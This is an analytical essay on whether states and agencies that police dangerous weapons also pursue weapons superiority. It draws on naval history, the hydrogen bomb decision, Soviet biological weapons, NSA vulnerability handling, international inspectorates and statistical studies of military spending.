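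Besides protecting its old fleet, Britain had another reason to hold back. Lambert explains that the British and French navies needed different ships. Napoleon III wanted to frighten Britain into supporting his plans for Europe, and his ironclads were cheap vessels for attacking dockyards such as Portsmouth. Britain needed ships that could command the oceans, and early ironclads were bad at this because their seaworthiness was doubtful and iron hulls fouled quickly. Even an admiral with no attachment to the existing fleet might have kept building wooden ships for a while.

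Lambert also argues that Palmerston never thought the ironclads a serious threat, but used the alarm to raise money. Most of it went on fortifying the dockyards and on policy outside Europe. The forts removed the danger without Britain having to build a matching fleet of ships for raiding dockyards. At the end of 1861 the French emperor gave up the power to raise extra funds without his parliament's approval, which in effect ended the race. The bureaucratic motive also played a part, since the army's engineers and artillerymen wanted new forts and so talked up the risk of invasion.

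Other historians see less confidence in British policy. Howard Fuller argues that British boasts about the navy far exceeded what it could do in a war, especially against coastal defences, and that the government constantly worried about the empire's safety. If he is right, the Admiralty's patience in 1858 was more of a gamble than Lambert allows. McTavish, in *Building a Warrior*, faults both sides for neglecting industry and the economy, and concludes that the Admiralty sometimes reacted to change and sometimes sought it. Whichever account is best, the timing of the ironclads fits the rivalry motive, because Britain could have built one earlier but decided to do so when France did.

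### Why Britain went first with Dreadnought

In 1906 the Royal Navy appeared to do the reverse. HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. The new ship made every existing battleship second-rate, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Critics complained at the time that the navy had thrown away its lead.

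Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the British navy, thought Britain's lead was about to disappear. The American Congress had authorised two battleships with a single calibre of heavy gun in March 1905, and Japan had begun building one that May. Britain laid down Dreadnought in October and finished it in little more than a year. If Fisher was right, holding back would not have preserved Britain's lead, as in Etro's model of firms.

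A calculation shows how Walker and Fisher could both have been right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain's position is worth 100 if nobody builds the new ship, 60 if Britain builds it first, and 50 if a rival builds it first and Britain has to catch up. Waiting is then better if the chance of a rival going first is below 80 per cent. If catching up would be slow and leave Britain with only 20, waiting is better only if that chance is below 50 per cent. In 1858 no other country could build iron ships on Britain's scale, so Britain could let a rival go first and still catch up. By 1905 the United States and Germany each produced more steel than Britain, and a late start would have done more damage to its position.

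The older explanation of Dreadnought is that Britain was responding to Germany's growing fleet. Jon Sumida and other historians have since given more weight to money and to the threat from French and Russian cruisers, and they point out that Fisher himself preferred fast battlecruisers to battleships. On either account, the navy had particular foreign competitors in mind. Dreadnought comes closest of these cases to the displacement motive, because Britain acted before any rival had such a ship at sea. But while Tabarrok's world government would have to imagine its future challengers, Britain's rivals already existed, and two of them had started on ships of this kind or had the money to do so.

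A study that began with famous ships such as Warrior and Dreadnought would overstate how readily the Royal Navy innovated, because it would miss the weapons that the navy considered but dropped. A fairer sample would include every proposal that reached the Admiralty, sorted by whether a foreign navy was already working on the same thing.

Building the first dreadnought didn't keep Britain safe for long. Germany began building its own in 1907, and because the new type had made older battleships less valuable, Germany had fewer ships to catch up with than before.

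## Agencies and states that police weapons they also possess

The Admiralty had a lead at sea to protect, but it was not responsible for keeping battleships away from other countries. After 1945, several governments and agencies did take responsibility for restricting a dangerous technology while building or keeping it themselves, and many of their papers are now public. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) offer a comparison because they are international inspectorates that police weapons they do not possess.

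### A commission that built bombs and regulated reactors

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946. Congress borrowed the Baruch Plan's idea of putting development, production and control in one agency, although the plan itself never won Soviet support. From January 1947 the Commission ran the plants and laboratories of the Manhattan Project. By law, the government owned every plant that made significant amounts of fissionable material and the Commission controlled the technical information, so no American company could lawfully compete with the Commission.

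David Lilienthal, who had chaired the consultants behind the plan for an international Authority, became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and hoped to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy. General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organisation, recalled Truman telling Lilienthal in 1948 that his main job was to produce weapons. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history of these years, describes an "inexorable shift" from the early hopes to the needs of war. Its title comes from a phrase officials used "to justify, or perhaps to rationalize" the growing arsenal.

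Part of this growth came while no other country had the bomb. The Commission tested improved weapons in the Pacific in 1948 and enlarged its plants. Truman later gave a reason close to the displacement motive. In his memoirs, quoted in *Fission or Fusion* (2019), he wrote that until there was international control, his country "had to be ahead of any possible competitors". That includes rivals who had not yet appeared. But he published the memoirs several years after the Soviet Union got the bomb, which may have coloured his memory. The Soviet Union was also already a rival in the late 1940s, with a much larger army in Europe that American leaders counted on the bomb to offset.

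### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged his colleagues to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon then called the "Super". The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, and eight of the nine members met at the end of October.

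The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the odds of producing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", within five years at better than even, but saw no military need that could justify it. None of the eight members present would support a high-priority programme. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop the weapon. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate with. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing "considered in any light". They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought it highly probable that the United States could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

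In the same report, they asked for urgent studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. They wanted to keep a strong nuclear arsenal against a known rival but opposed developing the next weapon.

By 1949 Oppenheimer no longer thought laboratory study alone could settle the question. He and his colleagues reported that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and they wanted the public to know that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and firing it.

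The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission split three to two in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman against developing the bomb for the time being. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and build it if the talks failed. Dean warned that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Smyth answered that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

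Smyth's argument, like the Admiralty's in 1858, depended on how long it would take to catch up. All five commissioners accepted that the weapon would take at least three years to build, that the Soviet Union could probably build it just as fast, and that the United States would detect the first Soviet test. A government that waited for that test might spend three years without an equivalent weapon. The advisers thought the atomic stockpile would be enough in the meantime, but Dean and Strauss weren't willing to rely on it.

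Later events suggest that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before developing a hydrogen bomb, it might have been behind only briefly. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb partly powered by hydrogen fusion in August 1953, and one comparable to the full American weapon in November 1955. The United States took two years and nine months from Truman's decision to its first full test. At the same pace, an American programme begun after the 1953 test would have succeeded around May 1956, about six months behind the Soviet Union, and by then the United States had over 2,000 atomic bombs. Nobody in 1949 could have known this, and Soviet scientists might have moved faster if their American counterparts had publicly held back.

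### Why Truman went ahead

The arguments that prevailed in the debate over the hydrogen bomb were about a named rival. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that Soviet possession of the bomb without American possession would be "intolerable". Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wanted the country to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", a standard that covers potential rivals but requires only equality. He cited as a precedent the interwar naval ratios, under which the United States had accepted a fleet no larger than Britain's.

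According to Hewlett and Duncan, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, believed that only American nuclear superiority stopped the Soviet army from sweeping across Western Europe. He was calling for superiority, but over an existing enemy rather than a potential rival.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence, for less than ten minutes. He thought the country should never use such weapons, but told them that Russian behaviour left no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to object, Truman interrupted to say that a senator had talked about the weapon in public, and there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) spoke of defence against "any possible aggressor" and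 promised to continue only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

Truman's remark about the excitement points to a political pressure that none of the four motives quite covers. That morning Acheson, now secretary of state, had told Lilienthal that pressure from Congress ruled out any delay, and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, agreed that they had to protect the President. They feared a political defeat at home, which is a mild form of displacement. Truman could not use the bomb against his domestic opponents, but he needed to be seen ordering it. An overseer that did not answer to a legislature or voters would not feel this pressure.

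There was bureaucratic pressure too. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". In February Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the Commission to the armed forces, admitted that the military had not yet set a requirement for the weapon. Lilienthal complained that since 1947 the Commission had never received information to support the military's requests for bombs. But Norris Bradbury, the director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that concentrating on the Super could displace other promising research there.

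The timing of the American hydrogen bomb programme is most consistent with rivalry with the Soviet Union. Scientists had suggested the bomb during the war, but the United States gave it low priority during its four years of nuclear monopoly and high priority within months of the first Soviet atomic test. Technical difficulty may explain some of the earlier delay, since calculations in 1950 showed that the favoured design would probably fail. Scientists found a workable design in 1951, and the first full test followed in November 1952.

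A spy case then strengthened the argument for speed. Two days after Truman's decision, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had taken part in wartime discussions of the Super at Los Alamos, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Although American research had probably helped the Soviet Union, Johnson soon responded by calling for more research in an "all-out program".

The hardest fact to reconcile with Tabarrok's claim is that most of the commissioners and all the advisers present opposed a crash programme to build the weapon. The pressure for it came largely from Congress, the Pentagon and laboratory scientists. This shows that officials in charge of an overseer don't always want every capability within reach. But the commissioners and advisers could not stop the programme, because the decision was Truman's.

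### What the split of 1975 did and did not separate

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and gave the Commission the job of promoting the new industry as well as regulating its safety. By the 1960s critics said the Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power eventually agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. In January 1975 its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its weapons laboratories and reactor promotion went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

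The Commission was abolished over complaints that it had grown too close to an industry it wanted to succeed. This is regulatory capture, which Tabarrok also expects of modest overseers, but it has little to do with superior weapons. If the duty to regulate had been driving the weapons work, separating the two should have slowed that work. Instead, the laboratories went on designing warheads for the armed forces under departments that licensed no reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has regulated reactors ever since without a weapons programme, and it buys much of the research it needs from outside laboratories.

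This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the old Commission's two jobs concerned different parties. It built bombs to use against the Soviet Union, and it licensed American electricity companies, none of which was in a position to overthrow it.

### The United States as guardian of non-proliferation

The American government as a whole is a better test, since it has tried to stop other states from getting the nuclear weapons it has. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that this has been an independent aim of American strategy since 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening the world economy. The tools, used on friends as well as enemies, include treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action. Gavin argues that the government used them to protect the United States from nuclear attack and to preserve its freedom of action.

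American efforts to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons have ranged from diplomatic pressure to bombing. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants and sounded out Moscow about cooperating, without success. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up a plant that could have produced plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan close down a secret nuclear programme. In June 2025 it bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection and were very unlikely to attack the United States, so fear of a nuclear strike can't fully explain these efforts.

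The desire to preserve freedom of action comes closer to the displacement motive. A small state with a few bombs could not replace the United States, but it could make American intervention in its region too dangerous. The United States therefore has an interest in suppressing proliferation even where it has no quarrel with the state concerned. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin criticises the theory that nuclear weapons make great powers secure once they can retaliate. The theory failed to predict American nuclear strategy or the effort the United States put into non-proliferation. A government that felt secure because it could retaliate would have had less reason for either.

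Suppression can also give the guardian a reason to arm that is unrelated to its own survival. The United States persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to forgo nuclear weapons partly by promising to defend them with its own. Allies might doubt that Washington would risk American cities to keep that promise, but it would be easier to believe if American forces could destroy most of the enemy's weapons first. Here oversight does create demand for superior weapons, as Tabarrok expects, but the purpose is to reassure the states under oversight. That demand should fall if allies stop fearing attack, whereas a regime afraid of displacement would keep arming.

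The end of the Cold War provides a rough test, because the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal. In February 1992 Pentagon officials drafted a planning document, soon leaked to the press, whose first objective was to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival. It proposed to deter potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", an unusually plain statement of the displacement motive for a government paper. Officials softened the text after an outcry, but the national security strategy of 2002 again called for forces strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from trying to equal American power.

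The United States ended explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and cut its stockpile from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 3,750 in 2023. If it had built these weapons mainly out of fear of future challengers, we would expect it to have kept more of them. But the cuts don't rule out that motive. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike, because it had kept improving its missiles while Russia's forces decayed. Some of those improvements came from programmes that started during the Cold War, so bureaucratic momentum could also explain them. The planners of 1992 may also have thought that conventional forces and alliances would discourage rivals better than more warheads would.

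### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. Those six months produced little. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

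China has resisted arms control talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. When the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date and announced no arms control talks. The three states with by far the largest arsenals still agreed that other states should not have nuclear weapons.

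All nine nuclear-armed states, not only these three, continued to improve their arsenals in 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026), which draws on figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They had about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* estimates the American and Russian share at about 83 per cent, which is roughly 8,100 warheads.

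All nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, which counts against explaining the trend by a state's role as overseer. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are doing so even though they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or have left it, and none of them polices nuclear programmes worldwide. The American demand to include China in arms limits looks like a response to an actual rival, since China already has nuclear weapons and is building more. A dominant state that wanted to freeze its lead of about eight to one would also make this demand. A proposal for equal limits would favour the rivalry explanation, while a proposal for a permanent ratio would suggest that the aim is to keep the lead.

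### A guardian of the biological weapons ban that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, with the United States and Britain. Depositaries keep the official text and record which states have joined. They have no inspectors, and the convention didn't create any, so the role gave the Soviet government little power to enforce the ban. Its real power was its veto in the UN Security Council, where states can bring complaints about suspected violations.

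Soviet leaders had begun a large secret expansion of their biological weapons programme by the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

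Russia has kept most of the relevant archives closed, so evidence of the Soviet leaders' reasons comes mainly from memoirs and interviews. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States also had a secret biological weapons programme, and that President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American programme was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false stories of a continuing programme. If so, the deception contributed to the Soviet threat.

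Soviet scientists had a bureaucratic motive for supporting the biological weapons programme: it funded their research. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind under Stalin, who backed the pseudo-scientific theories of Trofim Lysenko. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that modern molecular biology had military uses. Military money then paid for research that the Academy of Sciences could not otherwise have afforded, according to Igor Domaradskij, who helped to run the programme. Ovchinnikov's argument worked because the generals feared falling behind.

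Alibek's experience offers a rough test of the two motives. In December 1991 he toured former American biological weapons sites and concluded that the United States had no programme. Someone motivated only by rivalry should then have wanted to stop, and Alibek did resign. But by his account, his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans, so they remained interested in the programme even without evidence of the threat. The account of his change of heart comes mainly from Alibek himself, who gave it after moving to the United States.

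None of these accounts describes the programme as a way for the Soviet leadership to keep its position against challengers without such weapons. The records of the other two depositaries also make it doubtful that the role itself corrupts. Britain had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and the United States destroyed its stocks before the convention came into force. The Soviet Union, the only one of the three to break the ban, was also the most convinced that another was cheating.

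The convention allows research for protection, which leaves room for honest disagreement. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet to learn how it behaved. Officials called the work defensive, while some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. An inspector who found the copy could not have settled the dispute by examining the object alone.

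### An agency that mends software and breaks into it

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's most sensitive computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. Both jobs require knowledge of software flaws. When the agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer so that everyone can install a repair, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on its targets. Secrecy leaves American users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

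The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and how much damage American companies and foreign relations would suffer if the secret came out. The manufacturer should normally hear within seven working days of a decision to disclose, and the board reviews each flaw it keeps secret every year. The NSA provides the secretariat. Agreements with foreign partners or suppliers can exclude some flaws from the process.

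The published figures favour disclosure, but they are incomplete. In 2015 the NSA reported that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say when it disclosed them, so it may have used some first. The government later reported that 39 flaws were disclosed to manufacturers or the public in 2023, including ten that the board had reconsidered after earlier decisions. It did not publish the number it kept.

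The longer an agency keeps a software flaw secret, the greater the risk that somebody else will find or steal it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 unknown flaws in 2017, and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using other data in the same year, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. If the rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25 per cent on the first estimate and about 56 per cent on the low end of the second. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told the company only after a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen its tools. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and the group published the tool that exploited the flaw in April. In May,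 WannaCry, a criminal program built on that tool, spread to some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Bostrom imagined a similar danger, in which secrets leak from a government's own secure laboratories.

The NSA has also worked to keep others from protecting their communications. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted a chip that would have let officials read messages under a court order. A leaked NSA strategy for 2012 to 2016 included the aim to "influence the global commercial encryption market". The NSA wanted some encryption to stay weak because its lead over foreign targets depended on that weakness, whereas an enforcer that wanted only to protect people would welcome stronger encryption.

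This is suppression for the sake of a technological lead, so it is closer to the conduct Tabarrok predicts than the hydrogen bomb is. But the reason the documents give is that the agency wanted to read the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. They don't treat encryption as a way somebody might take over the agency or the state. Some of those targets already existed, though a general ability to read messages is also useful against future enemies.

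Other officials have seen the conflict of interest, including a review group appointed by President Obama, which in 2013 recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency, as Congress had done with reactor safety in the 1970s. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016, arguing that each side learns from the other. In 2019 it set up a cybersecurity directorate, and in January 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows. The knowledge motive is real here, since people who break into systems learn how to defend them, but the same argument also helps the NSA justify keeping a large organisation together.

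### Inspectors without weapons

The IAEA and the OPCW have to detect cheating without a weapons programme of their own. The budget figures in the table are approximate and refer to the mid-2020s.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | 1957 | 1997 |
| Access | Declared nuclear material, and more sites in states that accept an additional protocol | Declared sites, and any other site if a member demands a "challenge inspection" |
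| Response to a violation | Report to its members and the UN Security Council | Recommend measures to its members, or refer the case to the United Nations |
| Regular budget | A little over €400 million a year, more than a third of it for safeguards | About €80 million a year |
| Dangerous material | Samples for analysis, and a reserve of reactor fuel | Small amounts of chemicals for its laboratory |

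The American government spent about $19 billion on its nuclear weapons laboratories and plants in 2024, over forty times the IAEA's regular budget. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons, can use force. When Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients in 2013 and 2014, OPCW inspectors checked the work while national governments supplied the ships and did most of the destruction. The OPCW owned none of the 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members had declared, but by July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all of them.

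Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited an Iraqi nuclear site but failed to discover a large weapons programme, part of which used an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Their main handicap was legal, although the failure seemed to confirm the 1946 consultants' prediction that an agency which only inspected would fall behind the science and miss what it was looking for. The inspectors checked the material that Iraq declared and had little right to look in other buildings. From 1997, an additional protocol gave inspectors wider access, and about 140 states have since brought it into force.

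The IAEA lacked expertise in nuclear weapons, so after the 1991 Gulf War, specialists from nuclear-armed states joined its teams in Iraq to interpret what the teams found. This arrangement gives inspectors the knowledge they need without a new weapons laboratory, but it makes them depend on governments with their own weapons and interests. States under inspection notice this dependence. After its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and accused it of helping to prepare the way for the attacks.

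The chemical weapons treaty lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack, and requires it to declare its main facility for making them. A government can test gas masks within this limit, but such testing would not justify a stock of many tonnes. The limit applies only to chemicals on the list. Members added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England.

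The inspectorates' lack of weapons does not prove that their ambitions are modest, since their member states would never have paid for any. Their officials' requests are better evidence. The IAEA's statute allows it to acquire plants and store nuclear material, but it has made little use of these powers. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed putting the most sensitive parts of the nuclear fuel industry under multinational control. He sought this tighter suppression on the grounds that states could come close to a bomb while obeying the rules. Governments were unwilling to give up their plants. One of the few results of the wider debate was an IAEA-owned reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a state can buy if its normal supply of reactor fuel fails. The fuel is unsuitable for a bomb without much further enrichment.

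The head of an inspectorate can fear being displaced. In April 2002 the United States forced out José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, in a vote of 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani attributed his removal to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty before the war. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return. A secret stock of nerve agent would not have protected him, because the member states could remove him by vote and also paid the staff.

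## What statistics show about arms spending and threatened governments

The evidence so far comes from a handful of states, and historians know many of these cases because something dramatic happened. Statistical studies also include uneventful years and countries that did nothing, but no data set records why a government armed. Researchers infer the motive from what predicts its spending, such as a rival's arsenal, unrest at home or the previous year's budget. None of these studies covers a regime without rivals, the kind Tabarrok's 2022 essay describes. The United States in the 1990s comes closest.

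### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known model describes the arms of two hostile countries, x and y, as they change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. In the first, ky is the country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term −ax is what Richardson called "fatigue", the drag from the cost of the arms the country already has. The constant g is its "grievance", a push to arm that doesn't depend on either side's arsenal. The second equation has the same three terms for the other country.

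If fatigue outweighs reaction (ab is greater than kl), the two countries settle down, and the first ends up with arms of

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

If reaction outweighs fatigue, both arsenals can grow without limit. Richardson thought that such growth could lead to war.

In these terms, the rivalry motive belongs in k. The displacement motive belongs in g, because it would continue without a rival. If a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10, each country settles at 20. If one of them then disappears, the other settles at g/a, which is 10. The arms a government keeps after its main rival has gone are therefore a rough measure of everything except rivalry. This measure can't be used to separate fear of displacement from bureaucratic momentum, since both would keep g high.

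*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews attempts to fit Richardson's equations to real budgets, which have had mixed results. Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. But arms industries with influence at home could produce the same growth, as could two countries that were both reacting to a third. Most surveys of later work find little evidence of a stable relationship between rivals' budgets. India and Pakistan were a partial exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both openly became nuclear powers.

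Part of the trouble is that the model is so loosely specified. Estimates depend on the exchange rate used to compare budgets, the years covered and the other variables included, so researchers who try enough versions can usually find one that supports what they already believed. The same fatigue term could also represent bureaucratic inertia or gradual adjustment towards a target. Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher, rejected the idea of action and reaction and argued that armaments policy follows a country's internal priorities. The weak statistical results give his view some support, but they don't specifically support the displacement motive.

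Smith also reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that when a larger military effort brings more than proportional returns, the dominant power's lead in its chosen technology tends to grow. This gives weaker opponents a reason to choose a different technology, such as terrorism. An oversight regime with unbeatable missiles could therefore find its challengers turning to the cheap weapons it was set up to control.

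### American weapons during the Cold War

In the 1960s and 1970s, many American scientists and officials believed that their country regularly overestimated Soviet forces, built up its own forces in response, and so provoked a real threat. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?* (1976, reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). He collected 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51, and the top of the range reached the actual number in only nine.

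Wohlstetter also found that American spending on long-range nuclear forces and the defences against them fell from $32.6 billion in the 1952 financial year to $7.7 billion in 1976, measured in 1976 prices. Adding a share of the Pentagon's overheads makes the decline less steep, but by one common method the 1962 budget was still nearly twice that of 1976. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built missile launchers fast enough to have more than the United States by 1971.

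The United States had a large lead in intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, but it let the Soviet Union pass it in numbers while cutting its own military budget. Richardson's first equation predicts the opposite, since growth in one side's arms should push up the other's. The figures are at least as hard to reconcile with Tabarrok's claim.

But spending is a poor measure of superiority. The Air Force retired many hundreds of bombers and tankers and much of its overseas base network, and relied more on missiles. Wohlstetter himself thought new technology had made American forces less vulnerable and easier to control. By his count, the number of offensive warheads rose by roughly half between about 1959 and 1972, while their average explosive power fell by more than three quarters. His count ends when the United States was just beginning to put several independently aimed warheads on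 each missile, which soon raised the number much further. A government could have sought a better arsenal throughout this period while paying less for it.

Wohlstetter was also a party to the dispute, having argued for missile defence and against general limits on military innovation. The political scientist Michael Nacht compared forecast totals with actual totals and thought the forecasts had improved over the decade. Wohlstetter replied that they only looked better because each new forecast included more launchers that the Soviet Union had already built. When he compared only the expected additions, the errors had grown. His evidence against habitual exaggeration is strong for these years and these weapons, but it doesn't show why the United States developed the weapons it did.

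Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) compares how the United States and the Soviet Union developed new weapons, especially battlefield nuclear weapons. In the United States, the ideas usually came from scientists in weapons laboratories and mid-ranking officers. They built support among colleagues, then promoted the weapon to Congress and senior officials, often citing a Soviet threat that had played little part in the original idea. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged such initiatives, and major programmes tended to begin when the leadership ordered a response to foreign developments.

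Evangelista's evidence comes from detailed cases, so it can't show how common each pattern was. It suggests the bureaucratic motive for the United States and rivalry for the Soviet Union. Tabarrok's global surveillance state would presumably be more like the Soviet system, with tight secrecy and decisions made at the top. If Evangelista is right about how such systems innovate, a world regime might develop few new weapons, because it would have no foreign weapons to respond to.

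### How strongly spending responds to threats

A wider sample helps show whether the superpowers were unusual. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. To measure danger by more than a rival's budget, they first estimated the chance that each pair of countries would have a fatal military dispute, based on factors such as distance, trade, alliances, relative economic size and whether each was a democracy.

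They then combined the risks for each pair into one figure for each country and year. *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, an earlier version of the paper, also describes this step. If disputes are independent, a country with five neighbours that each pose a 1 per cent risk has a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. The measure predicts conflict from conditions known beforehand, so it doesn't treat a war as the cause of the spending that preceded it.

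Each one-percentage-point increase in this risk was associated with about 3 per cent more military spending, after allowing for national income, democracy and the spending of friends and enemies. A country whose risk rose from 2 to 7 per cent would therefore spend about 16 per cent more. This supports the rivalry motive, since the danger comes from particular countries that a government can name. Studies that allow a country's spending to depend directly on its neighbours' spending have also found such a link.

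The effect looks less useful for predicting future budgets. In *Forecasting military expenditure* (2014), Böhmelt and Bove reworked the model for 141 countries and tested it on held-back data. They split the measure of threat into its parts, with enemies' spending as a separate variable. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in enemies' spending raises a country's own spending by only about 0.4 per cent in the same year. Budgets carry over from year to year, so a lasting rise would eventually raise the country's spending by between 5 and 6 per cent.

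Böhmelt and Bove's full model had a typical forecasting error only about 3 per cent smaller than the error from assuming that no budget would change. Leaving out enemies' spending barely changed the error, while leaving out a country's own past spending roughly tripled it. We would expect budgets to persist like this if armed services and contractors defended them, but also if governments responded sensibly to threats that change slowly. For example, India's budget last year already reflects its rivalry with Pakistan, so adding Pakistan's budget can't improve the forecast much.

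They also found that countries with a larger share of world output spent more on their armed forces than their income alone would predict. This may be because dominant states spend more to stay dominant. But the estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and it probably depends heavily on the United States, which had by far the largest economy and faced the Soviet Union for most of the period. Military budgets also consist largely of wages, fuel and maintenance, which have little to do with getting ahead in a new technology.

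### American research after the Soviet collapse

Research budgets are closer to what Tabarrok's claim is about. The Soviet Union, the rival that had justified most US military research spending, dissolved in December 1991. According to the Pentagon's budget tables, funding for research and development fell from about $36.5 billion in the 1990 financial year to about $35 billion in 1996, a drop of about a sixth after inflation. Funding for buying weapons fell from about $81 billion to just over $42 billion, a drop of more than half after inflation.

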